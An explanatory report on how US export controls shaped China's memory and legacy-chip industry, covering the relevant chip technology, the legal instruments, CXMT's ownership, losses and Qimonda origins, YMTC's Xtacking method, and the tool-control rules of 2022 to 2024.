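# Export controls and the rise of Chinese memory and legacy-chip makers

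## Memory chips, legacy chips and what an export control does

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how to certain destinations. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to AI chips and to the machines that make advanced chips. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the very fast stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. The Chinese companies in this report mostly make more ordinary products. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) makes NAND flash, which stores files. Nexchip makes older kinds of chip to other companies' designs.

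Four years into the controls, CXMT is earning record profits and took about a tenth of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, yet no Chinese manufacturer can produce HBM in volume, as Tom's Hardware reported in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). This seems odd because HBM is a stack of DRAM chips. Part of the explanation is manufacturing and part is the law, since the American rules apply separately to goods, factories, companies and people, and only some of them cover CXMT.

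### What the chips do

A chip is a piece of silicon, usually smaller than a postage stamp. Its billions of components "store, move, and process data", in the words of GAO, the US government's auditor. Logic chips process data and memory chips store it. DRAM holds each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so it has to be refreshed constantly and loses its data when the power goes off. NAND flash traps the charge behind an insulator, where it stays for years, but reading and writing take far longer than in DRAM.

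An AI server uses all of these at once. The trained model, a very long list of numbers called weights, is stored on solid-state drives made of NAND. When the server starts up, it copies the weights through ordinary DRAM, which serves the general-purpose processor, and into the memory attached to the AI chip. The logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, then reads them from that memory over and over. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing hardware, logic dies and HBM stacks usually sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell processor connects two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM this way.

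HBM is fast mainly because it has so many wires. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, a stack of HBM3E, the generation that CXMT is now trying to make, holds eight or twelve DRAM dies and has a connection 1,024 bits wide, and each wire carries up to 9.6 billion bits a second. At eight bits to a byte, the stack delivers up to about 1.23 terabytes a second. LPDDR, the low-power DRAM made mainly for phones, is no slower per wire. CXMT rates its best LPDDR5X at 10.7 billion bits a second, but a typical phone package is only 64 bits wide, so it delivers about 85 gigabytes a second, about a fourteenth as much.

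Slower memory is more of a problem when a chatbot writes an answer than when it reads a question. Reading involves a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip fetches, but writing requires it to fetch the model's weights again for every word or piece of a word. China's Huawei sells two versions of its Ascend 950 processor with the same logic die. One has memory that Epoch AI thinks is probably close to LPDDR and moves 1.6 terabytes a second. The other has HBM and moves 4 terabytes a second. If a model has 100 gigabytes of weights and uses all of them at each step, a single pass through memory takes at least 62 milliseconds with the slower memory and 25 with HBM. Each user therefore gets at most 16 words or pieces of words a second from the first chip and 40 from the second, however fast the arithmetic units are. A country with plenty of LPDDR and little HBM can still build AI chips, but they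 will be poor at tasks such as writing answers.

Most memory makers design and manufacture their own products. In logic chips, a company such as Nvidia or Huawei usually designs the chip and a separate company, called a foundry, manufactures it. Taiwan's TSMC took 69.9% of world foundry revenue in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC*, while those three foundries together took about 13.5%. SMIC is China's largest foundry. It makes Huawei's AI processors, but the vast majority of its output is legacy chips.

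Legacy chips are logic and analogue chips made on older processes, usually 28 nanometres and above, though the cutoff is a convention and Tom's Hardware's survey of the foundries puts it at 22. The nanometre figure, or "node", was once a measurement of the transistor but is now closer to a generation name. Legacy chips drive displays, run car electronics and control industrial machines. They also regulate the power supplies of AI servers, including those with the newest processors.

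### From wafer to working chip

Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are now mostly 300 millimetres across. A factory, or fab, builds the circuits layer by layer over several weeks and then cuts the wafer into dies. The industry measures a fab's size by the number of wafers it starts each month. Each of CXMT's three working fabs can start around 100,000 a month.

Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects are spread roughly evenly across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, yield falls exponentially with die area: yield = e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. Epoch AI suggests this is probably why Huawei moved from two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres in its 2025 processor to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950. At a hypothetical but plausible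 defect rate of 0.2 per square centimetre, 26% of the larger dies and 45% of the smaller ones would work. Ignoring waste at the edges, one wafer would yield about 28 working large dies or 79 working small ones, and the small dies would provide about 70% more usable silicon.

DRAM makers build spare rows and columns of cells into each die and switch them in to replace those that fail. Logic designers can use this method only to a limited extent. Stacking reduces DRAM's advantage, because one bad die or joint can ruin a whole HBM stack.

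In lithography, a machine prints the chip's pattern by shining light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the lines can be. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light, and a single exposure gives lines a little under 40 nanometres wide at best. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and can print much finer detail in one exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that decision "should, in principle, foreclose" the two- and three-nanometre nodes to Chinese firms.

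With multipatterning, DUV can print finer features than a single exposure allows. The factory prints one fine layer in several steps, each placing lines between those already there. This takes more machine time per wafer and creates more chances for error. CXMT makes all its DRAM this way, without EUV.

### The three-firm market and how to measure it

Before CXMT's rise, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States made almost all DRAM. DRAM is a commodity, built to common standards so that a buyer can swap one maker's chip for another's, and prices collapse whenever the industry has built too many factories. Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, and Micron then bought Elpida.

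The market researcher Counterpoint puts CXMT's share below 1% in 2023, according to the South Korean newspaper Financial News (2026). In the second quarter of 2025, the big three still held 94%. The changes the newspaper reports imply that SK Hynix had about 39%, Samsung 33% and Micron 22%. CXMT had 4%, and all other makers together had 2%.

These are shares of revenue, as a notice from a Chinese trade-promotion body, CCPIT's *Chinese memory chipmaker narrows gap to global top three* (2026), makes explicit. News reports often leave the measure out, and it matters a great deal. Revenue share counts money earned, bit share counts memory shipped, and capacity share counts wafers processed. Take an invented firm, X, that runs a fifth of the world's DRAM wafers on an older process and sells mostly cheap products:

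| | Firm X | All other firms | X's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 200,000 | 800,000 | 20% (capacity) |
| Memory per wafer | 1.2 terabytes | 2.2 terabytes | |
| Memory shipped | 240,000 terabytes | 1,760,000 terabytes | 12% (bits) |
| Price per terabyte | $4,000 | $6,000 | |
| Revenue | $0.96 billion | $10.56 billion | 8.3% (revenue) |

The 20% and 8.3% figures are both correct, and a competitor could cite either one depending on how alarmed it was. If a shortage then raises every price to $9,000, X's revenue share rises from 8.3% to 12%, even though it makes no more chips than before. A jump in revenue share during a price boom is therefore weak evidence of a jump in production, which has to be measured in bits or wafers.

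HBM makes market shares even harder to compare because it takes more wafer area per bit than ordinary DRAM and normally sells for more. A maker that switches to HBM can therefore lose bit share while its capacity share stays the same and its revenue share rises. Research firms also differ slightly on the same measure. For the second quarter of 2026, Counterpoint put CXMT's share of DRAM revenue at 10%, while TrendForce put it at 9.5%.

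### Controls on goods and on factories

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs American export controls under the Export Administration Regulations. A sale needs a licence only if the item falls under American jurisdiction and a rule requires a licence for that sale. The Bureau stresses in its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* that an item can meet the first condition without meeting the second, and most American goods go abroad without a licence. Where a licence is required, the effect depends on how officials treat applications, and they start from a presumption of denial for Chinese buyers of advanced chipmaking tools.

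The October 2022 package combined several instruments. In *US Drops New Export Controls*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff counted four new entries on the list of controlled goods, "2.5" new rules on foreign-made products (one expanded an existing rule), two rules on end uses and end users, and one "immense restriction on US person activities". An imaginary order shows how they differ. A Chinese DRAM factory wants to buy an etching machine, which carves patterns into the wafer, from a company in California.

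The first thing to check is the machine's specification. The Commerce Control List gives each controlled type of product a code and a technical description. If the etcher fits a description that the rules control for China, it falls under an item control, and the seller needs a licence whoever the buyer is. The October 2022 rule created new codes for advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking machines, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The ban on HBM sales is also an item control and covers all of China.

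If the etcher is too ordinary for any such entry, the seller has to consider the factory. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's end-use control, set out in *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, the seller needs a licence for any item under American jurisdiction, however simple, if they know it will help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese facility that produces "advanced-node" chips. In 2022 the threshold was 16 or 14 nanometres for logic and 128 layers for NAND, according to *Prohibited US Person Activities* (Georgi, Hassoun and colleagues, 2022). DRAM has its own threshold. If the seller does not know what the factory makes, the requirement covers only chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the control list. Packaging and testing do not count as production if they leave the chip's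 technology level unchanged.

The end-use control applies to individual facilities, so the same company can buy freely for one plant and hardly at all for another. Applications for plants in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or a listed partner country get a presumption of approval, provided no Chinese company holds a majority. Samsung and SK Hynix, which run some of their biggest plants in China, stand to gain from this. The control's weak point is that it depends on what the seller knows. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that this knowledge standard limits companies' liability for what buyers do with their products.

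### Controls on named companies

The Entity List names organisations that American officials reasonably believe are involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to national security or foreign policy. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined at times by the Treasury, generally decides who goes on it. Each entry has its own licence requirement, which may cover everything under American jurisdiction. Selling a listed buyer even an ordinary etcher for an old factory can therefore require a licence, which officials are likely to refuse.

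As of September 2025, CXMT was not on the list and could still buy American chipmaking equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The interagency committee had approved it for listing in 2025, but the administration held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). Without a listing, what CXMT may buy depends on the product and the factory. This partly explains its success, because American suppliers could keep serving it for DRAM below the advanced-node threshold.

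Listed firms can also reorganise to avoid controls that apply by name. Huawei, on the list since 2019, sold its phone business Honor to a state-backed consortium in November 2020. The Bureau never listed Honor, which resumed licensing technology from American firms. A rule of September 2025 would close part of this gap by extending the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50% or more. Stakes of 30% and 20% held by two listed firms would be enough (National Law Review, *BIS’s 50% Rule*, 2026). But Washington has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027, when its extended trade truce with Beijing is due to end.

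### Goods made abroad, and people

American law can still apply if the etcher's maker is in Japan rather than California, by several routes. One is that a foreign product going to China comes under American jurisdiction if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. A $10 million machine with $3 million of such parts is covered, while one with $2 million is not. For some advanced tools there is no minimum, and a single American chip on a circuit board can be enough. Some of these provisions do not apply where the exporting country has its own control. Japan has controlled the most advanced kind of DUV machine since July 2023 and the Netherlands since September 2024.

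The Foreign Direct Product Rule goes further, because it can cover a product that contains nothing American. It applies when a foreign product is made directly from specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made from such technology or software. Chip factories nearly everywhere use American machines, so the rule could cover chips made almost anywhere. The Bureau therefore limits each version of the rule to certain products combined with certain destinations or buyers. In 2020 it applied one version to any company in the world that made chips for Huawei with American technology. The same principle lets the United States restrict sales to China of HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea.

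Even specialists disagree about how the versions fit together. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting AI chips to China, on the Entity List, but without "Footnote 4", the mark that extends a listing to foreign-made goods. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argued that the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's purchases, because TSMC makes most Nvidia processors in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, replied that another foreign-product rule already covers advanced AI processors worldwide, and that the listing adds a presumption of denial. This reading seems the better one for top-end chips, and it implies that the omission matters mainly for less advanced products.

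Even when a machine contains no American parts and relies on no American technology, Washington can still restrict what Americans do with it. Under the current federal code, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, an American needs a licence to ship, arrange shipments of or service such equipment for an advanced-node factory of a company headquartered in China. The legal basis is an older ban on supporting weapons of mass destruction.

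This provision had the most immediate effect in 2022. ASML, though Dutch, told all its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rules, according to RANE's *The U.S. Deals China's Semiconductor Sector With Its Biggest Blow Yet* (2022). The current text is milder because it exempts individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in listed partner countries. An American engineer at ASML would therefore no longer need a personal licence, though one employed by a Chinese chipmaker still would.

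### The Pentagon's list

News reports often call CXMT "blacklisted", usually referring to a separate list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The Pentagon publishes this list every year under Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021. The Pentagon may list a company for ties to the Chinese armed forces or for contributing to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion", which includes some affiliations with civilian ministries. The June 2026 edition has 188 names, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*.

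The Pentagon's Section 1260H list restricts the department's own purchasing and is not an export control. Since 30 June 2026 the department may not buy directly from listed firms, and a ban on indirect purchases follows a year later. A listing does not by itself forbid anyone to trade with the company, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026). For an American exporter, a customer's presence on the list is at most a "red flag", a reason to check more carefully whether the customer is a military user and the sale therefore needs a licence under other rules.

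CXMT and YMTC were on the Pentagon's list in 2025, absent from a version that the Pentagon published and withdrew in February 2026, and back on it in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military*. Wang (2026) reported in *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs* that by August CXMT was suing to overturn its designation while trying to use the worldwide memory shortage to win customers abroad. Winning the suit could help CXMT's sales, because buyers that supply the Pentagon have reason to avoid a listed firm's chips, but it would not change which machines CXMT can buy.

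## How Hefei built a memory maker and a foundry, 2015 to 2022

Nexchip was founded in May 2015 and CXMT in June 2016, both in Hefei, the capital of the inland province of Anhui. Each began with just 10 million yuan of registered capital, about $1.5 million. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, describe how Hefei takes a large stake in one leading company and then brings suppliers to settle around it. The city had done this with the display-panel maker BOE before either company existed, and later did so with the electric-car maker NIO.

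### Nexchip and its Taiwanese partner

Nexchip was the easier project. Its main product, the display-driver chip, sets the voltages that control the brightness of each pixel on a screen, and it can be made well with processes that were already old in 2015. Hefei had a large panel maker that could use these chips but little experience of running a chip factory, so it turned to Powerchip, a Taiwanese manufacturer.

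The company history in Nexchip's draft Hong Kong prospectus, 晶合集成's *歷史、發展及公司架構* (晶合集成 is Nexchip's Chinese name), shows that a city company, Hefei Construction Investment, owned every share at the start, while Powerchip's role was technical cooperation. Powerchip became a shareholder in later funding rounds. By November 2020 it held 27.44%, while the city company held 31.14% directly and controlled a fund with another 21.85%, so the city still had a majority. News reports usually describe Nexchip less precisely, as a joint venture between Powerchip and the city's investment arm, as in The Next Web's *China’s Nexchip seeks up to $890m in Hong Kong share sale*.

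Nexchip's first factory opened in 2017 with a 110-nanometre process and reached 10,000 wafers a month in 2018, about a tenth of one CXMT fab's capacity today. In 2022 Nexchip's revenue passed 10 billion yuan. That year DIGITIMES listed its processes as 150, 110 and 90 nanometres, and it was starting to make display drivers at 55 nanometres. All of these processes were far too old to fall under the American end-use control of October 2022.

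Powerchip has since sold most of its stake. In April 2026 it agreed to sell 5% of Nexchip to a subsidiary of Huaqin, a Chinese electronics manufacturer, for 26.41 yuan a share, or about 2.65 billion yuan. That left it with 8.07%, according to Nexchip's shareholder notice, *关于持股5%以上股东拟协议转让公司股份暨股东权益变动的提示性公告* (2026). Powerchip's former president, Tsai Kuo-chih, was still Nexchip's chairman when the company listed in Hong Kong that July, according to KrASIA's *China's Nexchip has global ambitions as legacy chips thrive in AI's shadow*. The city's group still controlled 39.71% of the shares in early 2026.

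### Who owns CXMT

DRAM was a much harder business to enter. Zhu Yiming, who launched CXMT with the city, had studied physics at Tsinghua University and electrical engineering in New York State, then worked in Silicon Valley. In 2005 he returned to China and founded GigaDevice, which designs flash chips and has foundries make them. A DRAM company has to develop the memory cell and the manufacturing process together, so Zhu needed a factory. Hefei supplied 14.4 billion yuan (about $2 billion) of the 18 billion yuan budget for the project's first phase, according to Wang and colleagues.

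That 80% was a share of the project's funding, and it did not correspond to a share of the company. At first the founders owned all of CXMT's parent, which did research and had few assets. A city company, Changxin Integrated, handled the factory buildings and provided loans or guarantees. In November 2018 Changxin Integrated took over the whole parent company and then contributed the buildings to it. The parent, whose Chinese name is 长鑫科技, set out the sequence in a reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, 长鑫科技 (2025):

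| Period | Main shareholders | Who controlled the company |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 to November 2018 | Founding team, 100% | The founders |
| November 2018 to October 2020 | City company, 100% | The city |
| October to November 2020 | City company, 64.74%; development zone, 35.26% | The city |
| November to December 2020 | Qinghui Jidian partnership, 69.01%; city company, 30.99% | Nobody |
| December 2020 to February 2022 | Qinghui Jidian, 38.59%, later 32.46%; outside investors | Nobody |
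| From February 2022 | Qinghui Jidian, below 30% (21.67% by late 2025); about 60 holders in all by then | Nobody |

For two years, CXMT was an ordinary state company. Its finance staff reported their spending to the city's companies every week, and a decision to lease equipment had to go to the city's state-assets commission. In October 2020 the city company sold 35.26% of CXMT for 7 billion yuan, which valued the whole company at about 19.9 billion. The buyer was an investment company owned by the Hefei development zone where CXMT has its headquarters.

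A month later the city and the zone moved 69.01% of the shares into Qinghui Jidian, a partnership they had formed with Zhu. CXMT was about to raise money from outside investors, who wanted the core team and the founding shareholders tied to the company. The zone owns 51.09% of the partnership, the city 48.90% and Zhu's firm 0.01%. Zhu's firm runs the partnership and decides how it votes on routine matters at CXMT's shareholder meetings. All three partners must agree on major decisions, such as issuing new shares. If they cannot, the zone decides because it has the largest share.

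The Shanghai exchange asked whether Hefei still controlled the company in practice. 长鑫科技 replied that the city did not, and cited a board meeting in May 2023 at which the director recommended by the city voted against extra borrowing by a subsidiary, while Zhu's side voted in favour. The company had an interest in giving this answer, since the listing rules require two years without a change of controller. Still, the makeup of the board supports it, as the city had put forward only one of the eleven directors.

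Public bodies together owned just over half of CXMT before its 2026 listing, though no single one controlled it. Companies and funds under the city's control held 13.27%, and the city's and the zone's shares of the partnership amounted to another 10.6% and 11.1% of CXMT. The second national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, held 8.73%, and Anhui province's investment company held 7.91%. The total excludes any stakes held by state-owned banks and insurers.

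Hefei kept helping CXMT after giving up control of it. In August 2022 a city company made a one-year loan to the CXMT subsidiary building a new plant, because the parent was short of funds. In December 2024 a city-controlled fund paid 2 billion yuan for the CXMT stake held by an affiliate of Country Garden, a troubled property developer. The price was 2.22 yuan a share, about 15% less than investors had paid that June.

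### Losses and who could bear them

CXMT needed owners willing to bear years of losses. According to its draft prospectus, 长鑫科技's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), the company lost 8.3 billion yuan in 2022, 16.3 billion in 2023, 7.1 billion in 2024 and 2.3 billion in the first half of 2025. By mid-2025 its accumulated deficit, meaning past losses minus past profits, was 40.9 billion yuan. The deficit fell to about 36.65 billion by the end of 2025, CXMT's first profitable year.

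Most of the deficit therefore dates from 2022 and after, when CXMT was expanding quickly. A new factory depreciates whether or not its output sells at a profit, and a glut of DRAM pushed prices down in 2022 and 2023. By Wang and colleagues' figures, the chips CXMT sold in 2023 cost more than twice as much to make as customers paid for them. The company also spent about a third of its revenue on research and development from January 2022 to June 2025.

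Wang and colleagues argue that Hefei could bear such losses because, unlike a private venture fund, it had no investors expecting their money back by a fixed date. They add that the city's investment vehicles never reduced their stakes. One did in 2020, but it sold to the development zone, so the shares stayed within local government.

CXMT also raised private money. In February 2022 twenty investors, including Alibaba and GigaDevice, put in 18.6 billion yuan for about 17% of the company, which valued it at roughly 108 billion. Some of the increase in valuation since 2020 came from cash that other investors had added in the meantime. The city's contribution mattered most in the first years, before CXMT had a product to show other investors. The city's bet eventually paid off on paper. 王 (2026) reported in *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* that CXMT expected a profit of 50 to 57 billion yuan for the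 first half of 2026, more than the whole deficit.

Hefei's help went beyond shares and loans. Two companies that package and test memory chips operate next to or across the street from CXMT's factory, and one of them, Xinfeng, earns over 99% of its revenue from CXMT. A gas plant on the site supplies most of the factory's nitrogen and other bulk gases. State investment vehicles also took control of Wenyi Technology, which makes equipment for moulding plastic around finished chips.

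### What Qimonda left behind

A new DRAM maker also needed a working memory cell and some protection from the patents of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. CXMT got both from what was left of Qimonda, a bankrupt German company. Qimonda was once the world's second-largest DRAM maker, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese DRAM Maker CXMT Signs Patent Deal With Rambus*.

Each DRAM cell has a capacitor that holds charge and a transistor that controls access to it. Qimonda built its capacitors in deep trenches in the silicon, while its main competitors stacked theirs above the transistors. As cells shrank and prices fell, the trench design became unprofitable, and in late 2008 Qimonda decided to give up ordinary DRAM. By then its engineers had developed a 46-nanometre-class process that replaced the trenches with stacked capacitors and used a feature called the buried wordline.

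A wordline is the wire that switches on a whole row of transistors. In older designs it ran across the surface of the silicon. Qimonda sank it into a narrow trench, which let the cells sit closer together. Engineers measure a cell's area in units of F², where F is roughly the width of the finest line the process can print. The new layout cut the cell's area by a quarter, from 8F² to 6F². With F at 46 nanometres, the area falls from about 16,900 square nanometres to 12,700, so a wafer holds up to a third more cells without finer printing. The buried wire also gives current a longer path through the transistor, which reduces leakage, and it interferes less with the wires that carry the data. All three leading DRAM makers now use a buried wordline with a stacked capacitor, so CXMT started from a design that was still current.

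The patents reached CXMT through WiLAN, a Canadian patent-licensing company. In June 2015 its subsidiary Polaris bought about 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications from Infineon, Qimonda's former parent, for around 30 million euros. On 5 December 2019 WiLAN and CXMT announced two agreements (WiLAN 2019). CXMT licensed many of the DRAM patents under one and bought some outright under the other. The companies did not disclose the price.

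CXMT is unlikely to have learned how to make its first chips from these patents. Three days before the announcement, Shilov (2019), in *ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is Ramping up Chinese DRAM Using Qimonda IP*, reported that the company had already started production on a 19-nanometre process. Patents are also public documents, and the licence added the legal right to use the inventions. Zhu presented the deals as a way to "secure rights to operate its DRAM business".

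CXMT had to get the manufacturing knowledge from elsewhere. Its leaders have said publicly that it obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents, though they are the only source for that figure. Such files can include detailed process settings and test results that patents leave out. But Qimonda's cell was a 46-nanometre-class design that had never gone into volume production, and CXMT began at 19 nanometres, so documents from 2009 cannot fully explain how it got there.

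### The engineers and the Korean cases

CXMT also drew on former Qimonda staff. Qimonda's research centre in Xi'an had employed 400 to 500 engineers. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed technology group, bought the centre, but some of Qimonda's people joined CXMT. From Germany, CXMT recruited Karl-Heinz Kuesters as a consultant. He had spent 24 years at Siemens, Infineon and Qimonda and had run the early development of the stacked capacitor. Wang and colleagues think he was valuable because he knew which of Qimonda's choices to keep and how to turn a laboratory cell into one that a factory could make by the million.

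Ping Er-xuan, who became the public face of CXMT's technical plans, had worked at Micron, SanDisk and the toolmaker Applied Materials in the United States. He described the company's path from Qimonda's 46-nanometre process to the 10-nanometre class, the industry's label for processes between 10 and 19 nanometres. CXMT also offered high pay to engineers in Taiwan, and dozens of Koreans have reportedly worked for it.

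South Korean prosecutors regard some of this recruitment as a cover for theft and have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison in a case about Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process, and the case went to appeal. In December 2025 prosecutors indicted ten people in a wider case, alleging that one engineer had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before leaving Samsung.

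If true, the allegations would help explain how CXMT got from Qimonda's old design to a modern process in about three years. But CXMT would still have had to adapt any steps it copied to its own machines and materials, and it has kept improving its process since. Wang and colleagues consider CXMT's own engineers, many of them Chinese nationals who had worked at foreign companies, more important to its later progress than anything it inherited.

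### Fujian Jinhua

What happened to Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese DRAM company, could have happened to CXMT. Jinhua was building a factory on the south-east coast at about the same time, with technology from the Taiwanese foundry UMC. It also recruited DRAM engineers in Taiwan, mainly from Micron and the local firm Nanya, according to the trade site CDRInfo. Micron accused Jinhua and UMC of using its trade secrets.

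In October 2018 the Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List, a step that required no trial and took effect at once. It argued that the new factory's output could threaten the survival of American companies that supply chips for military systems. American toolmakers then pulled their engineers out of the unfinished plant. About a year later, CDRInfo described the company as "pretty much 'dead'". American prosecutors had meanwhile charged both Jinhua and UMC. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020, but a federal judge in California acquitted Jinhua in February 2024, more than five years after the listing.

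Jinhua's fate probably made CXMT more careful about publicising the origin of its technology, but is less likely to have changed what it built. CXMT had chosen Qimonda's design before Jinhua got into trouble, and any newcomer to DRAM would have needed patents. The usual view is that Jinhua's experience taught CXMT to have a documented, non-American origin for its technology. The dates fit this view, since the Qimonda agreements came fourteen months after Jinhua's listing, just as CXMT was starting to sell chips. CXMT later took a patent licence from the American company Rambus too. Caixin's *Chipmaker Secures Patent Deals as China Seeks to Break Foreign Tech Dependence* (2019) linked the deals more generally to the trade dispute with Washington, which had exposed how much China relied on foreign suppliers.

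### YMTC's two wafers

China's NAND maker, YMTC, took a more original technical approach. Tsinghua Unigroup, which had bought Qimonda's Xi'an centre, founded it in the central city of Wuhan in 2016 with money from the Big Fund and the province of Hubei. By then, NAND makers had stopped trying to shrink their memory cells and were stacking them in dozens of layers instead. A NAND chip needs control circuits to read and write those cells, and manufacturers usually put both on one wafer. Circuits placed beside the cells take up space, while circuits placed underneath can be damaged by the heat needed to make the cells.

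In a method it calls Xtacking, YMTC makes the cells on one wafer and the circuits on another, then turns one over and joins the two face to face through millions of tiny metal contacts. Because the circuits never go through the high temperatures of cell manufacturing, YMTC can use faster transistors for them. It can also work on both wafers at the same time. However, it has to process two wafers for each finished one and align them very precisely, and a fault in either wafer or in the bond can spoil the chip.

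The extra trouble became easier to justify as the number of layers grew. By early 2025 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, had found a fourth-generation Xtacking chip with more than 200 layers in a consumer solid-state drive, as it reported in *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs*. In February 2025 South Korean media reported that Samsung, the world's largest memory maker, had agreed to license YMTC's bonding patents for a coming generation of NAND with over 400 layers. YMTC was thus reportedly set to earn license fees nine years after its founding, whereas CXMT had needed a defunct German company's patents to enter its market.

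## The first controls on chipmaking tools, October 2022 to December 2024

CXMT could process about 70,000 wafers a month in 2022, when the United States first restricted tools for advanced chip factories in China. By 2024 it could process 200,000, according to a DIGITIMES estimate cited in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. CXMT bought foreign machines on a huge scale to expand. American law left room for these purchases because the restriction depended on how advanced a factory's chips were, and CXMT's process was close to the limit.

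### The three thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the October 2022 rule around the chips that a factory makes. As BIS (2022) explained in a public briefing that month, a Chinese factory counts as advanced if it makes any one of these:

- logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or below with non-planar transistors, in which current flows through a raised fin or through channels surrounded by the gate, instead of along the flat surface of the silicon
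- DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, the half-pitch being half the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern
- NAND flash with 128 or more layers

The NAND threshold is the easiest to check, since anyone who cuts a chip open can count the layers. The DRAM threshold was more open to dispute, because process names are not exact measurements.

For a factory over a threshold, the licence requirement covered even spare parts, and none of the usual licence exceptions applied. BIS expected this part of the rule to add only 25 licence applications a year, compared with 50 from the new control on advanced tools and 1,600 from the controls on AI chips and the computers that contain them. Perhaps BIS thought that few factories would exceed a threshold, or that few companies would apply for licences they were unlikely to get.

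BIS justified the thresholds on military grounds. Denser chips run faster, store more and help with work such as simulating missiles and nuclear explosions. American law already barred exporters from knowingly helping with such work. But China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian and defence industry, made it hard for a toolmaker to know who would use a factory's chips. The toolmaker could more easily find out what kind of chips the factory made.

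### Selling to the older line

Suppose a Chinese company has one factory making DRAM with a half-pitch of 17 nanometres and another making it at 19. Under the 2022 rule, an American supplier needed a licence to sell a cleaning machine to the 17-nanometre factory. It could usually ship the same machine to the 19-nanometre factory without one, unless the machine itself was on the control list. The buyer could then physically move the machine to the 17-nanometre factory.

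Many tools work equally well on old and new production lines. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which CSIS quotes, argued that most machines for etching, cleaning, inspecting and depositing material at 7 nanometres could plausibly be used at 28. It accused SMIC of ordering tools for 28-nanometre production and using them for 7. Industry sources also told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and YMTC had bought American equipment through networks of shell companies and partners. The rule as written was the strictest in the 2022 package, but it applied only when the seller knew what the factory was doing.

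A chipmaker could also describe its process differently. CXMT reportedly told American officials that the process it had called 17-nanometre was closer to 18.5. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT 18.5nm node allegedly complies with U.S. export rules*, citing DIGITIMES, reports that this change put the process on the permitted side of the threshold. CXMT then planned to add capacity for 40,000 wafers a month at Hefei and wanted tools from ASML and from the American companies Applied Materials and KLA.

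This was not necessarily a trick, since BIS itself later concluded that the 18-nanometre standard did not describe real DRAM well.

Exporters who were unsure whether the controls applied to a factory could ask BIS for an advisory opinion. BIS generally does not publish these opinions and mostly decides them without the other departments that help write the rules. According to CSIS's industry sources, the opinions greatly expanded the legal trade in tools with China. BIS could also notify an individual supplier that its sales to a particular customer required a licence.

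### Two groups of tools

The first major revision came in October 2023. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more types of tool to the control list and extended the licence requirement beyond China to Macau and about two dozen other countries, including Russia and Iran. The DRAM threshold stayed at 18 nanometres.

In December 2024 BIS made much larger changes with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory. The rule separated tools that are useful only for advanced chips from tools that older factories use too. Exporters need a licence to send the advanced-only tools anywhere in China. For the shared tools, whether they need one depends mainly on the factory or the company buying them.

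In this sorting, BIS relaxed some controls by moving seven kinds of equipment out of the China-wide group, including certain etching, annealing and cleaning machines and less advanced DUV lithography. BIS (2024) reasoned that these tools had legitimate uses in older factories and did not justify a licence requirement for the whole country.

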